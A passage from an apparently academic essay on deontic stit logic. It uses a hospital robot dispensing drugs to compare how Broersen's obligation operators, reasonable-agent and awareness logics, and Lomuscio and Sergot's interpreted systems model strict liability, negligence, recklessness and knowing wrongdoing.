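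Not knowing which action one was performing is a common excuse, and often a good one. If someone has swapped the labels on two bottles, the robot may give the drug while believing that it is giving the substitute. An epistemic stit model can represent this simply as uncertainty between d2 and s2. With types, the modeller would have to redescribe the choices as "give the contents of the left-hand bottle" and "give the contents of the right-hand bottle". That is possible here, but the modeller must work out what the robot knows before settling what its actions are.

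### Knowledge before, during and after the choice

The K of a model with types and the K of its transformed version represent knowledge at different stages of a decision. The first leaves out what the agent is now choosing, and the second takes it into account. Game theorists call these *ex ante* and *ex interim* knowledge, and they add *ex post* knowledge, which an agent has once everyone's choices have come to light. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define all three, together with *know-how*. Their formulas use an operator Y, "in the previous state", and [Ags], "all agents together see to it that":

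| Kind of knowledge | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | □K□Xφ | Whatever the agent chooses, it knows that φ is inevitable next. |
| Ex interim | K[a]Xφ | The agent knows that its present choice guarantees φ next. |
| Ex post | XKY[Ags]Xφ | In the next state, the agent knows that everyone's choices together have brought φ about. |
| Know-how | □K◇K[a]Xφ | Whatever the agent chooses, it knows that it could bring φ about knowingly. |

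Ex interim knowledge is knowingly doing, where the effect occurs in the next state. Ex ante knowledge implies ex interim knowledge, because whatever is inevitable holds throughout the agent's choice cell. Ex interim knowledge implies ex post knowledge if agents do not forget.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen apply the definitions to a story about two linked bombs, L and B. Ethan has activated a safety device on B but not on L. Luther has to cut a wire on L while his colleague Benji cuts one on B, and they have lost contact with Ethan and with each other. Cutting the red wire is safe only on a bomb whose device is active. In one version, neither man knows what Ethan did. Both cut the red wire, which gives the best odds, and L explodes. In the other, Luther secretly works for the bombers, has found out what Ethan did, and cuts the red wire so that L will explode.

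Luther performs the same act with the same result in both versions. In the first, he knows neither ex ante that the device on B is active nor ex interim that he is setting off L. He knows both in the second, the only version in which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold him morally responsible. The innocent Luther knows ex post that he and his colleagues have caused an explosion, but the blast was too powerful for anyone to tell which bomb went off. He learns of the explosion too late for this knowledge to affect the grade of fault for cutting the wire.

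Some of what an agent knows when it acts fits none of these stages. The traveller who knows that b will leave the window shut does not know ex ante that b will be infected, since he could sit elsewhere. He does not know it ex interim either, because his choice does not guarantee it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept this. They want their logic to allow that Luther somehow knows which wire Benji will cut, but they count such knowledge as neither ex ante nor ex interim.

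Knowing how to do something requires more than the possibility of doing it knowingly. The doctor who hurries past the cupboard satisfies ◇K[a]Xφ if the antidote happens to be inside, but she does not know how to save the patient, because she cannot rule out that the cupboard is empty. When uniformity holds, the two formulas are equivalent, so the simpler one suffices. The robot with the unread chart knows how to keep its patient unharmed, since it can withhold treatment at either moment, but it does not know how to treat him safely.

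## Obligations violated knowingly, recklessly or under strict liability

The formulas for knowledge and choice describe what the hospital robot brings about and what it knows while doing so, but they don't make it wrong to harm a patient. Defining a grade of fault also requires a norm that takes account of both the agent's choice and its state of mind.

### Obligation as the avoidance of a violation

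Standard deontic logic treats "it ought to be that" as a basic operator with its own ideal worlds. In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson found a way to do without it. He added a constant proposition, the "sanction", to a logic of necessity, and defined "it ought to be that φ" as follows (with Broersen's letter V for the constant):

□(¬φ → V)

In the Andersonian reduction, φ is obligatory when, necessarily, if φ is false, there is a violation. Stig Kanger had a similar reduction in a typescript that was circulating by 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. Some versions instead use a positive constant, which Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, reads as "the good thing", and whatever it implies is obligatory. In classical logic the two versions match, because "if φ is false, there is a violation"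 is equivalent to "if there is no violation, φ is true".

Bartha (1993), in *Conditional obligation, deontic paradoxes, and the logic of agency*, combines this reduction with stit. He takes the sanction constant to mean only that there is wrongdoing, or that someone has broken the rules. He warns against reading it as punishment or censure, since neither has any logical connection with obligation. He also restricts □ to the histories through one moment, because failing to do something can be wrong at one moment and harmless at another.

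It is less obvious what should replace ¬φ when the obligation is to *see to it* that φ. Bartha considers three candidates:

- □(¬[a]φ → V): there is a violation if a does not see to it that φ.
- □([a]¬[a]φ → V): there is a violation if a sees to it that it does not see to it that φ.
- □([a]¬φ → V): there is a violation if a sees to it that φ is false.

He adopts ¬[a]φ and rejects [a]¬[a]φ and [a]¬φ. His [a] is the deliberative operator, which is false of anything inevitable, so both rejected definitions oblige every agent to see to every tautology and every contradiction. The plain operator removes much of this difficulty. It makes [a]¬[a]φ equivalent to ¬[a]φ, and [a]¬φ no longer creates duties to bring about contradictions, except where every choice is a violation anyway. Duties to see to tautologies remain, but any choice fulfils them.

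Bartha uses promises to illustrate a drawback of the restriction to one moment. Someone who promises to call ought to call, and otherwise has no such duty, but the histories with and without the promise run through the same moment. Since □ covers all these histories, the duty must hold on all of them or on none. Replacing □ with the agent's own choice operator would let obligations vary with the choice, but then anyone who does something would automatically be obliged to do it. Broersen keeps □ and accepts that obligations depend only on the moment.

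He also makes V a property of the next state, where the effects of the choice appear, so it does not require that nobody broke a rule in the past. This avoids a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes for constants that cover all of time. A parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night only because people have stolen things in the past. If the ideal worlds were those in which nobody had ever broken a rule, they would contain no thieves, and the parent would have no reason to lock the door.

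### Broersen's five operators

Broersen defines five kinds of obligation, each of the form □(condition → [a]V), meaning that any choice by the agent that meets the condition guarantees a violation. His formulas use his next-state operator [a xstit]. For the robot, φ ("the patient will be unharmed") already concerns what happens next, so the plain [a] is enough, with V read as "there will be a violation".

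| Operator | Definition | Grade | What violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O[a]φ | □(¬[a]φ → [a]V) | strict liability | not guaranteeing φ |
| O′[a]φ | □([a]¬φ → [a]V) | strict liability | guaranteeing that φ is false |
| OK[a]φ | □(¬K[a]φ → [a]V) | recklessly | not knowingly guaranteeing φ |
| OK′[a]φ | □(K¬[a]φ → [a]V) | knowingly recklessly | knowing that one is not guaranteeing φ |
| OK″[a]φ | □(K[a]¬φ → [a]V) | knowingly | knowingly guaranteeing that φ is false |

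Broersen calls O[a]φ a "personal" obligation because an agent cannot fulfil it by luck or through the efforts of others. If O[a]φ is in force and the robot gives the untested substitute, it violates the obligation even on the history where the patient comes to no harm, because its choice does not guarantee safety. V therefore cannot simply mean that somebody gets hurt. O′[a]φ is more lenient and forbids only choices that make harm certain. Broersen assigns negligence to both formulas because neither contains a knowledge operator.

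Broersen moves the negation in ¬K[a]φ inside the knowledge operator and gets a grade, "knowingly recklessly", that is not in the *Model Penal Code*. He takes this as a sign that lawyers could draw finer distinctions than they do.

The robot can give the standard drug, which is safe at m1 and harmful at m2, where the patient is allergic. It can also give the substitute, whose effect is open at both moments, or withhold treatment. Its choices meet the five conditions as follows:

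| Chart | Choice | ¬[a]φ | [a]¬φ | ¬K[a]φ | K¬[a]φ | K[a]¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unread | drug at m1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| unread | drug at m2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| unread | substitute at m1 or m2 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| unread | withhold at m1 or m2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| read | drug at m1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| read | drug at m2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
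| read | substitute at m1 or m2 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| read | withhold at m1 or m2 | no | no | no | no | no |

A "yes" means only that the choice would violate the corresponding obligation if that obligation were in force.

At m1, the robot gives the drug without having read the chart. The patient is not allergic, and the choice guarantees that nobody comes to harm. The choice meets neither condition for strict liability, but it meets the condition for recklessness because, for all the robot knows, the patient is allergic. The robot therefore violates OK[a]φ but not O[a]φ.

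One can defend such a norm. OK[a]φ amounts to the rule "give nothing unless you know that it is safe", which a hospital might well want its robot to follow. Criminal law also has endangerment offences, which require no injury. But a charge of recklessly *causing* harm requires harm, and in this case there is none.

### The order of strength

An obligation of this form is stronger the easier its condition is to meet, because more choices then count as violations. One can therefore work out the order of the obligations from the order of their conditions. Whatever an agent knows is true, and no choice guarantees both φ and its negation. It follows that:

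- K[a]¬φ implies [a]¬φ, and it also implies K¬[a]φ.
- [a]¬φ and K¬[a]φ each imply ¬[a]φ.
- ¬[a]φ implies ¬K[a]φ.

The obligations stand in the reverse order:

- OK[a]φ implies O[a]φ.
- O[a]φ implies both O′[a]φ and OK′[a]φ.
- O′[a]φ and OK′[a]φ each imply OK″[a]φ.

Neither O′[a]φ nor OK′[a]φ implies the other, as the example of the robot with the unread chart at m2 shows. If giving the drug is the only violation, O′[a]φ holds but OK′[a]φ fails, because giving the substitute meets the condition K¬[a]φ and is not a violation. If giving the substitute is the only violation, OK′[a]φ holds but O′[a]φ fails, because giving the drug is certain to cause harm and is not a violation.

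The obligation for recklessness is thus the strongest of the five, and the obligation for knowing harm is the weakest. This does not fit Broersen's informal ranking by excuses, in which strict liability is the strongest, because his operator for recklessness is stronger than the one for strict liability.

Broersen notes that OK[a]φ implies O[a]φ when he discusses Lennart Åqvist's puzzle of the knower. If a guard ought to know that a robbery is taking place, and knowledge implies truth, standard deontic logic implies that a robbery ought to be taking place. Broersen replies that the obligations in his logic apply only to actions. An obligation to see to something knowingly does imply an obligation to see to it, and he considers this desirable. It is desirable as a principle about duties, but he does not note that it upsets his ranking of grades of fault, because it means that a person can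 be guilty of the reckless offence without having done what the strict-liability offence forbids.

The law arranges its grades differently, keeping the guilty act fixed and requiring a more demanding state of mind at each step, so proof of a higher grade also establishes the lower ones. The *Model Penal Code* contains this rule, as do a text of Oregon's criminal code held by the Oregon Secretary of State and the statute of the Pennsylvania General Assembly. Broersen's three conditions with a knowledge operator also follow it, since K[a]¬φ implies K¬[a]φ, which implies ¬K[a]φ. A robot that knowingly harms its patient therefore also meets both reckless conditions. This ordering does not hold between recklessness and strict liability.

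The reason is that ¬K[a]φ describes a *lack* of knowledge. Requiring the guilty act as well, with the condition ¬[a]φ ∧ ¬K[a]φ, doesn't repair the definition. Since ¬[a]φ already implies ¬K[a]φ, the combined condition is equivalent to ¬[a]φ, which makes recklessness the same as strict liability. Requiring actual harm doesn't help either. If the patient is harmed, the robot cannot have known that its choice would keep him safe, so ¬K[a]φ is again redundant.

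Broersen's verbal explanation of OK[a]φ fits OK′[a]φ instead. He describes the reckless agent as doing something that it *knows* does not exclude an unlawful outcome, which is K¬[a]φ, the condition of OK′[a]φ. If we define recklessness by OK′[a]φ and drop OK[a]φ, his ranking holds, since O[a]φ implies OK′[a]φ, which implies OK″[a]φ.

K¬[a]φ has problems too. The robot that gives the drug at m2 without reading the chart harms an allergic patient, but it does not meet K¬[a]φ, because the drug might have been safe. If it was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of allergy, it would be reckless under the *Model Penal Code*. But the substitute meets K¬[a]φ even if the risk is tiny and the patient urgently needs treatment. ¬K[a]φ can be met even by a robot that has harmed nobody. The legal concept requires actual awareness of a risk in addition to the harm, and the S5 notion of knowledge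 cannot distinguish that awareness from merely not knowing that all is well.

### When every choice is a violation

Broersen claims that O[a]φ and OK[a]φ have all the properties of standard deontic logic (KD), and that the other three operators, though weaker in other ways, still satisfy axiom D. Under axiom D, obligations cannot conflict, because if φ is obligatory, its negation is not. The counterexamples below, which are not in his papers, show that these claims need correcting.

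Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to withhold treatment, to give untested substitutes, and to give the standard drug to a patient whose chart it has not read. If the robot has not read the chart, every choice open to it is a violation, so □[a]V is true. A conditional with a true consequent is true whatever its antecedent, so every formula of the form □(condition → [a]V) is also true. The robot is therefore obliged to see to it that the patient is unharmed, that he is harmed, and even that a contradiction is true, so axiom D fails.

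Broersen's proof for O[a]φ rewrites the definition as □([a]φ ∨ [a]V). He then sets [a]V aside on the ground that a constant does not affect the logical properties of the operator. That is fair for the other laws of KD, but not for D. If O[a]φ and O[a]¬φ both hold, then on every history the agent guarantees φ or a violation, and also guarantees ¬φ or a violation. It cannot guarantee both φ and ¬φ, so it must guarantee a violation. This gives an exact result:

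(O[a]φ ∧ O[a]¬φ) ↔ □[a]V

Conflicting obligations occur when every choice is a violation, and only then. The same equivalence holds for OK[a]φ. For these two operators, axiom D therefore requires an added premise:

◇¬[a]V

At least one available choice does not guarantee a violation.

Bartha had already met this difficulty. He calls a moment at which the sanction is inevitable a *no-good-choice* moment, and notes that at such a moment everything is obligatory, everything is forbidden and nothing is permitted. His version of axiom D applies only when the sanction is not inevitable. Anderson's system had an axiom that violation is never necessary, but Bartha does not adopt a counterpart for moments, because an unreasonable authority might issue conflicting orders. That seems right for a hospital with badly drafted rules. A logic can describe the robot's predicament only if it lacks the axiom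 ◇¬[a]V, but it then also yields the useless conclusion that everything is obligatory.

The premise ◇¬[a]V also gives one form of the principle that ought implies can. On a history where the robot avoids violation, it fulfils all its obligations, so ◇¬[a]V and O[a]φ together imply ◇[a]φ. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) distinguish and formalise ten readings of this principle. They point out that it is central to existing deontic stit logics, though philosophers have understood it in many ways.

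For OK[a]φ, the agent must be able to see to φ *knowingly*, ◇K[a]φ. Let ψ be "the patient receives a medicine and is unharmed". A robot that has not read the chart has no choice that it knows guarantees ψ, so, given the premise, it cannot be under the obligation OK[a]ψ. Once it has read the chart at m1, it has such a choice, and the obligation becomes possible. Broersen mentions this as one way new knowledge can bring new duties. It also gives the robot a perverse reason to leave charts unread, unless reading them is itself a duty.

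For O′[a]φ, OK′[a]φ and OK″[a]φ, axiom D can fail even when the premise is true. Suppose that withholding treatment is the only violation and the robot has not read the chart. The robot then has no choice by which it knowingly harms the patient, so OK″[a]φ is trivially true and cannot be violated. OK″[a]¬φ, the obligation to see to it that the patient is harmed, is also true, because its condition is K[a]φ and the robot can knowingly keep the patient unharmed only by withholding treatment, which is a violation. Both obligations hold, although giving the drug or the substitute violates neither.

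The other two operators have similar counterexamples. If at m2 the drug and withholding are violations and the substitute is not, O′[a]φ and O′[a]¬φ both hold. If the substitute and withholding are violations and the drug is not, a robot with an unread chart is subject to both OK′[a]φ and OK′[a]¬φ. In general, such pairs can hold together because a choice may guarantee neither φ nor ¬φ, or the agent may not know which it guarantees, and such a choice may fall under neither condition.

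These conflicts are less alarming than they look, because being obliged at the knowing grade to see to φ means only that the agent must not knowingly prevent φ, and an agent can comply with both that obligation and its counterpart for ¬φ. Broersen observes that the three weaker operators do not allow two obligations to be combined into a single obligation to do both things. OK″[a]φ and OK″[a]¬φ therefore do not together imply an obligation to bring about a contradiction. For all five operators, an obligation to bring about a contradiction holds exactly when □[a]V does. The premise ◇¬[a]V therefore excludes such an obligation for all five, but it excludes obligations both to see to φ and to see to ¬φ only for O and OK.

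### What a single violation constant can record

All five definitions mark a violation with the same V, which does not record how grave the violation is. If a robot that has read the chart gives the drug at m2, its choice meets all five conditions. Suppose the hospital treats any certain harm as a minor breach under O′[a]φ and knowing harm as a grave one under OK″[a]φ. V is then true after the robot's choice, but it is also true after the same choice by a robot that has not read the chart. Telling the two cases apart requires checking which conditions held at the moment of choice.

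This also affects which rules a lawmaker can express. Because O′[a]φ implies OK″[a]φ, the rule against certain harm already includes the rule against knowing harm, so enacting the second rule as a separate and more serious offence changes nothing in the model.

Bartha's treatment of "gentle murder" has the same weakness. A man must not murder his neighbour, but if he does, he must do it gently. Bartha represents the second duty as an obligation to see to it that, if the man murders, he murders gently, and he states that this obligation does not follow from the ban on murder. Strictly speaking he is correct, but the only exceptions are moments when the man can murder only gently. When he can murder either gently or brutally, the ban makes every murder a violation, so it implies both a duty to murder gently, if at all, and a duty to murder brutally, if at all. The constant holds after both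 kinds of murder, so it cannot mark one as worse.

One remedy is to use several constants. Bartha says that the sanction should carry an index for the agent, so that it means "a does something wrong", and possibly another for the authority whose rules the agent breaks. He leaves the indices out because he discusses only one agent at a time. Broersen's V has no index for agents either, and he suggests adding one in future work. The agent index becomes necessary when there are several robots. Without it, if a robot on another ward has only forbidden choices left, a violation in the next state is inevitable for our robot too, which is then obliged to do everything.

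One could index V by grade in the same way, with separate constants for strict liability, recklessness and knowing violations. Obligations with different constants would then no longer imply one another automatically, and a lawmaker could enact a rule at one grade without the others. O[a]φ would still imply O′[a]φ, because both belong to strict liability and share its constant. The legal rule that a higher grade includes the lower ones would have to be added separately, for example as the axiom that a knowing violation is always also a reckless one. This seems better, because Oregon and Pennsylvania adopted that rule by legislation, and a logic should not make it true or false merely by how it defines obligation.

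### Not knowing the law

Three of the five operators depend on what the agent knows about *φ*, but none requires the agent to know that it is bringing about a violation. Someone who knowingly harms a patient violates OK″[a]φ even if they have never heard of a rule against it. The definitions thus incorporate the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse.

To allow the excuse, Broersen puts a knowledge operator in front of [a]V in the three definitions that already mention knowledge. For the knowing grade, the result is:

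KOK″[a]φ = □(K[a]¬φ → K[a]V)

The obligation now holds only if, in every choice by which the agent knowingly causes harm, the agent also *knowingly* brings about a violation. In the 2009 version of his paper, Broersen presented these variants as a way to incorporate the maxim that ignorance of the law does not excuse. In the 2010 version, he correctly uses them instead for a legal system in which it does.

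Suppose the robot has read the chart and knows that the patient is allergic, but has not read the hospital's rules. It cannot tell m2 from a third moment, m3, where the patient is also allergic but a research protocol permits giving him the drug. At m2 it gives the drug. It knows that it is harming the patient, but it does not know that it is committing a violation, because the same choice would be allowed at m3. OK″[a]φ is true at m2 and KOK″[a]φ is false. Under the second definition, the robot escapes liability because it has no obligation. In law, by contrast, an excuse usually leaves the duty in place, and the person who breached it goes unpunished.

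If the robot knew the rules, it would rightly lose this excuse. An S5 agent that knowingly harms someone knows that it knowingly harms him. If it also knows that knowingly harming someone is a violation, it knows that it is committing one. The same reasoning works for ¬K[a]φ and K¬[a]φ, because an S5 agent always knows whether these conditions hold.

Adding K to the definition of strict liability would excuse agents who are mistaken about the facts, which strict liability is meant to rule out. For example, a robot knows the rule against causing certain harm but has not read the patient's chart. It gives the drug at m2, and this choice guarantees a violation. The robot does not know this, because it cannot tell m2 from m1, where the same choice would have been harmless. K[a]V is therefore false because the robot is mistaken about the patient, even though it knows the law.

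Broersen dismisses a definition of that kind, □(¬[a]φ → K[a]V), as absurd because, he argues, an agent cannot knowingly bring about a violation by unknowingly failing to comply. But the formula is consistent. Suppose the hospital forbids both the substitute and giving drugs without reading the chart. A robot that gives drugs at m2 without reading the chart knows that it is violating the rule on charts, but not that it is failing to keep its patient safe. These are two separate violations, and with a single V the logic cannot distinguish them.

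American law generally fits the plain operators better than the variants with K[a]V. Under section 2.02(9) of the American Law Institute's Code, an offence does not require knowledge, recklessness or negligence about whether the conduct is illegal, unless the definition of the offence or the Code itself provides otherwise. Pennsylvania's statute has the same rule. An offence whose definition requires the offender to know that his conduct is illegal comes close to the variants with K[a]V. The Code also allows a limited defence, which *§ 13.03 Model Penal Code* (2018), part of a criminal law textbook, describes as reasonable reliance. It covers people who believe that their conduct is lawful because they relied on an official but mistaken statement of the law. K[a]V does not determine who has this defence, because it is false both of someone who asked the competent authority and got a wrong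 answer and of someone who never asked.

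## What a negligent agent should have known

Broersen groups negligence with strict liability. The only difference he sees is that people can argue about what a normal person would foresee, and therefore about which acts deserve strict liability.

This leaves out what makes negligence a fault. Suppose two patients are allergic to the hospital's standard drug. The first patient's chart records the allergy, but the second's does not, because nobody has tested him. A robot gives both patients the drug without reading either chart. Under strict liability, it is at fault both times. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it is negligent only if it *should* have been aware of the risk, which is plausible for the first patient and much less so for the second.

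### Why S5 has no room for an unnoticed risk

A negligent agent runs a risk that it has not noticed. The S5 law of negative introspection, ¬Kψ → K¬Kψ, makes this impossible. Let φ again be "the patient will be unharmed", and suppose that a robot that never considers allergies gives the drug to an allergic patient. It does not know that it is guaranteeing φ, so by negative introspection it knows that it does not know this: K¬K[a]φ. The logic therefore does not distinguish it from a robot that thinks about allergies and gives the drug anyway, although the Code separates negligence from recklessness by whether the agent is aware of the risk.

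S5 also cannot model the thoughtless robot by removing the allergy from the possibilities it considers. Because knowledge implies truth, the actual situation is always among those the agent cannot rule out. If the patient is in fact allergic, the robot must regard an allergy as possible.

Weaker logics do better on this point. S4 is S5 without negative introspection, and Li notes in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics* that logicians generally accept it as a good account of knowledge, even if some reject S5. In an S4 model, the robot can fail to know that the drug is safe without knowing that it fails to know this. With a belief operator, the robot can also be confident that the drug is safe when it is not, since beliefs can be false. But neither logic addresses whether the robot *ought* to have noticed the risk.

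### What a reasonable agent would have known

The Code compares the accused with a reasonable person in the same situation. The most direct way to put this into the logic is to add a second relation of uncertainty, for a reasonable agent in a's place. Broersen does not do this, and the definitions that follow are a reconstruction from the Code's wording. Kʳφ holds at an index when φ holds at every index that the reasonable agent could not tell from it. We assume that Kʳ obeys S5 and that the reasonable agent knows at least as much as a does, so Kφ → Kʳφ. The Code supports the second assumption, because it judges a failure to perceive a risk in light of the circumstances known to the person. An obligation at the grade of negligence is then:

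ON[a]φ = □(Kʳ¬[a]φ → [a]V)

There is a violation if a reasonable agent would have known that the choice did not guarantee φ.

As before, the patient is not allergic at m1 and is allergic at m2, where the chart records it. At another moment, m4, he is allergic but his chart records nothing. A reasonable robot reads charts, so it can tell m2 from the other two moments but cannot tell m4 from m1. Our robot has not read the chart, so it cannot tell any of the three apart.

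| Choice | ¬[a]φ (strict liability) | Kʳ¬[a]φ (negligence) | K¬[a]φ (knowingly reckless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug at m1 | no | no | no |
| drug at m2 | yes | yes | no |
| drug at m4 | yes | no | no |
| untested substitute at any moment | yes | yes | yes |
| withhold at any moment | no | no | no |

The new condition separates the two allergic patients. It is also always intermediate in strength, because K¬[a]φ implies Kʳ¬[a]φ, which implies ¬[a]φ. The corresponding obligations have the reverse order of strength, so O[a]φ implies ON[a]φ, which implies OK′[a]φ. Negligence therefore has its own place between strict liability and recklessness, as Broersen's informal ranking by excuses requires.

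The condition covers evidence that a reasonable agent would have collected, but not risks that such an agent would have noticed and been unable to resolve. Suppose many patients with blank charts turn out to be allergic. A careful nurse would then perceive a substantial risk at m4 and order a test, and a robot that didn't think of the risk would be negligent under the Code. Yet Kʳ¬[a]φ is false at m4, because the reasonable agent can't rule out that this patient is free of the allergy. Replacing the condition with ¬Kʳ[a]φ makes this robot negligent, but also one that gives the drug harmlessly at m1. Adding the requirement ¬[a]φ then turns negligence back into strict liability, for the same reason as with ¬K[a]φ.

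Kʳ also doesn't describe the agent's own mind. According to *Minding Negligence* (2022), people who think responsibility requires a mental state are sceptical of negligence because its mental state is one that the person would or should have had. The paper redefines negligence by a state that the person actually has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the same dispute about blame in general, over whether someone must be aware of what makes an act wrong or need only be capable of such awareness. The reasonable-agent relation fits the view that capacity is enough, provided that the standard requires only what the agent could have done.

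### Hazards that never come to mind

Logics of awareness drop the assumption that an agent considers every possibility. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed the original version. They kept K as *implicit* knowledge and defined *explicit* knowledge, E, by adding an operator for awareness, here written Aw:

Eφ ↔ Kφ ∧ Aw φ

In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) explain awareness of a proposition as being able to entertain it, without any view about whether it is true. For example, a woman reading a cookbook knows the colour of her phone implicitly but is not thinking about it. In their models, each agent has an *awareness set* of atomic propositions, and its awareness of longer formulas depends on that set.

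Let p be "the patient is allergic to the drug". Two robots have not read the chart, and only one of them has thought of allergies. Neither knows that p is false, and both know implicitly that they do not know it. But only the robot that is aware of p knows this explicitly. We can now tell the two apart:

- ¬K¬p ∧ Aw p: the robot has thought of the allergy and cannot rule it out.
- ¬K¬p ∧ ¬Aw p: the robot cannot rule out the allergy and has not thought of it.

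The first formula describes the reckless robot and the second the merely thoughtless one. We can express that the thoughtless robot *should* have thought of allergies by giving the reasonable agent an awareness set too and requiring that it contain p. This solves the problem of the blank chart. A reasonable robot would have thought of allergies at m4 and been unable to rule one out, so our robot is negligent if it harms the patient there. It is not negligent if it harms him through a side effect that nobody had heard of, because a reasonable agent would not have thought of that either. The logic still cannot express how substantial the risk was.

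The definitions have to mention a particular hazard. If we replace ¬p with the general proposition "the drug is safe", the distinction between the two robots disappears again. Both are aware of that proposition, so under Fagin and Halpern's definition both know explicitly that they do not know the drug is safe.

Kubono and Tojo find another fault in the definition. In their example, a student has learned all the theorems needed to work out an angle, but she doesn't think of one of them during the exam. Implicit knowledge includes everything that follows from what she has learned, so she implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees. She is also aware of that proposition, since the exam question mentions it. The definition therefore implies that she explicitly knows the answer, though she cannot work it out.

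The same thing can happen to a robot that has the chart in its memory. Suppose the chart records that the patient reacts badly to penicillin, and the robot's database lists the drug as a form of penicillin. The robot then implicitly knows that it is harming him. Since it is also aware of harm in general, Fagin and Halpern's definition makes it a *knowing* wrongdoer even if it never thought of allergies. Kubono and Tojo avoid such results by making agents also unable to distinguish situations that differ only in propositions outside their awareness, and by requiring explicit knowledge to hold despite this extra uncertainty. In a suitable model, the robot then does not explicitly know that it is causing harm, and the question becomes whether it should have consulted its own memory.

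Awareness sets do not describe another common way of overlooking something, which is failing to work out what follows from the things one is aware of. A chess player may be aware of every piece and every rule and still miss a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. Similarly, a robot may think of allergies but miscalculate how two drugs interact.

### The duty to know

Instead of describing what the reasonable agent would know, one can state the duty directly and say that the robot *ought to know* that the patient is allergic. Standard deontic logic then runs into Åqvist's paradox, the puzzle about the guard and the robbery. Li presents it with three sentences, where r is "the bank is being robbed":

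- The bank is being robbed: r.
- The guard ought to know that it is being robbed: OKr.
- The bank ought not to be robbed: O¬r.

The sentences are plainly consistent, but in standard deontic logic OKr implies Or, which contradicts O¬r.

Broersen's reply, that his obligations apply only to actions, works for duties to see to something knowingly, but a duty to *find out* is less straightforward. In his logic, the duty to see to it that one will know that p implies a duty to see to it that p, so the robot would have a duty to see to it that its patient is allergic. With the plain stit operator this is odd but harmless, because an agent trivially sees to whatever is inevitable, and the patient will be allergic whatever the robot does.

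Another idea is to require only that the agent know *whether* p, written O(Kp ∨ K¬p). This works well for the robot, since it does not imply that anybody ought to be allergic, but it fails for the guard. There is no robbery in any ideal world (O¬r), so the formula implies that the guard ought to know that the bank is *not* being robbed, even while the robbers are inside.

Li argues that a logic of "ought to know" should exclude such duties by the principle OKφ → φ. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if ought implies can, nobody has a duty to know one. Adding this principle to standard deontic logic and S4, however, has an awful consequence:

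1. OKKφ → Kφ is an instance of the principle, with Kφ in place of φ.
2. In S4, Kφ and KKφ are equivalent, so OKφ and OKKφ are too.
3. Therefore OKφ → Kφ.

Everyone would already know everything that they ought to know, and culpable ignorance would be impossible.

Li's solution builds on an idea of Risto Hilpinen's. When we say that the guard ought to know about the robbery, we treat the robbery as a fact about the actual world and say only that the guard ought to *believe* it happened. Li therefore evaluates formulas at a pair of worlds, the actual one and the one under consideration. The operator O replaces the world under consideration with an ideal one and leaves the actual one fixed. Li defines "the guard knows that r" as "actually r, and the guard believes that r". OKr then means that r is true in the actual world and the guard believes r in every ideal world.

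In Li's model of the example, the bank is being robbed in the actual world, but the guard believes it is not. In the only ideal world, there is no robbery, but the guard believes there is one. All three sentences are true, OKφ → φ is valid, and OKφ → Kφ is not. The ideal world is strange because the guard has a false belief in it. This does not matter if ideal worlds are only a device for computing obligations, but it makes them hard to understand as ways things ought to be.

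At m2 the patient is allergic, and Li's definition correctly implies that the robot ought to believe so. Because the definition treats knowledge as only true belief, a robot that assumes every patient is allergic fulfils this duty without opening a chart. The formula also contains no action, so it does not specify how the robot should find out about the allergy.

### What an agent would know if everything worked

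Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, start from computer systems instead. Each component has *local states*, which contain all the information available to it. The designer divides these into green states, which meet the component's specification, and red states, which do not. A component i knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system in which i has its current local state. Oᵢφ means that φ is true in every state of the whole system in which i is in a green state. Lomuscio and Sergot warn that Oᵢφ expresses only what is true whenever i works correctly, not an obligation on i.

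Consider only the states in which the robot is dispensing medicine, and assume that charts record every allergy. If the specification demands that the robot read the chart beforehand, the following holds, with i for the robot:

Oᵢ(p → Kᵢp)

Whenever the robot works correctly, it knows of any allergy the patient has. If it gives an allergic patient the drug without knowing of the allergy, it must be in a red state. The formula does not imply Oᵢp, so Åqvist's paradox does not arise. The specification determines what this robot should have known, so we don't need to imagine a reasonable robot for comparison.

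Whether a state is green depends only on the robot's local state, and a robot that has not read the chart has the same local state whether or not the patient is allergic. It is therefore in a red state at m1 as well as m2. In this model, the robot is at fault for not reading the chart, even if by luck no harm follows. Under the Code, by contrast, no one can be guilty of negligently causing harm unless the patient is harmed.

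Lomuscio and Sergot also define what component i knows *on the assumption that component j is working correctly* as Kᵢ(gⱼ → φ), where gⱼ means "j is in a green state". Suppose a records system j that flags allergies has crashed and shows no flag for a patient who is allergic to a drug. The robot knows that if the records system is working, the drug is safe. This does not imply that the drug is safe, and here it is not. But this conditional knowledge gives the robot an excuse that it would lack if it had ignored a flag. The robot also knows what it knows on this assumption, since Kᵢ(gⱼ → φ) implies KᵢKᵢ(gⱼ → φ).

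The excuse is good only if the robot was right to rely on the records system, and the formula does not specify when it is. The model also does not deal with attention. Lomuscio and Sergot ascribe knowledge from an outside observer's point of view, so a robot knows whatever its local state contains, even if it never uses the information. They acknowledge many other senses of "ought to know" that their operators do not capture.

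### Obligations that begin with information

Ignorance can be a breach of duty, but it can also prevent a duty from arising. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan (2005), in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, give the example of Uma, a physician whose neighbour is ill. She does not know this and nobody has told her, so she has no obligation yet to treat him. Kwong's (2010) slides on the paper include a second example, in which the neighbour's daughter Ann comes to Uma's house and tells her. Now Uma has to treat him or call for help. Broersen explains that such a duty can arise because agents consider fewer histories possible as they learn more, and the best of the remaining histories may require something that the best of the original ones did not.

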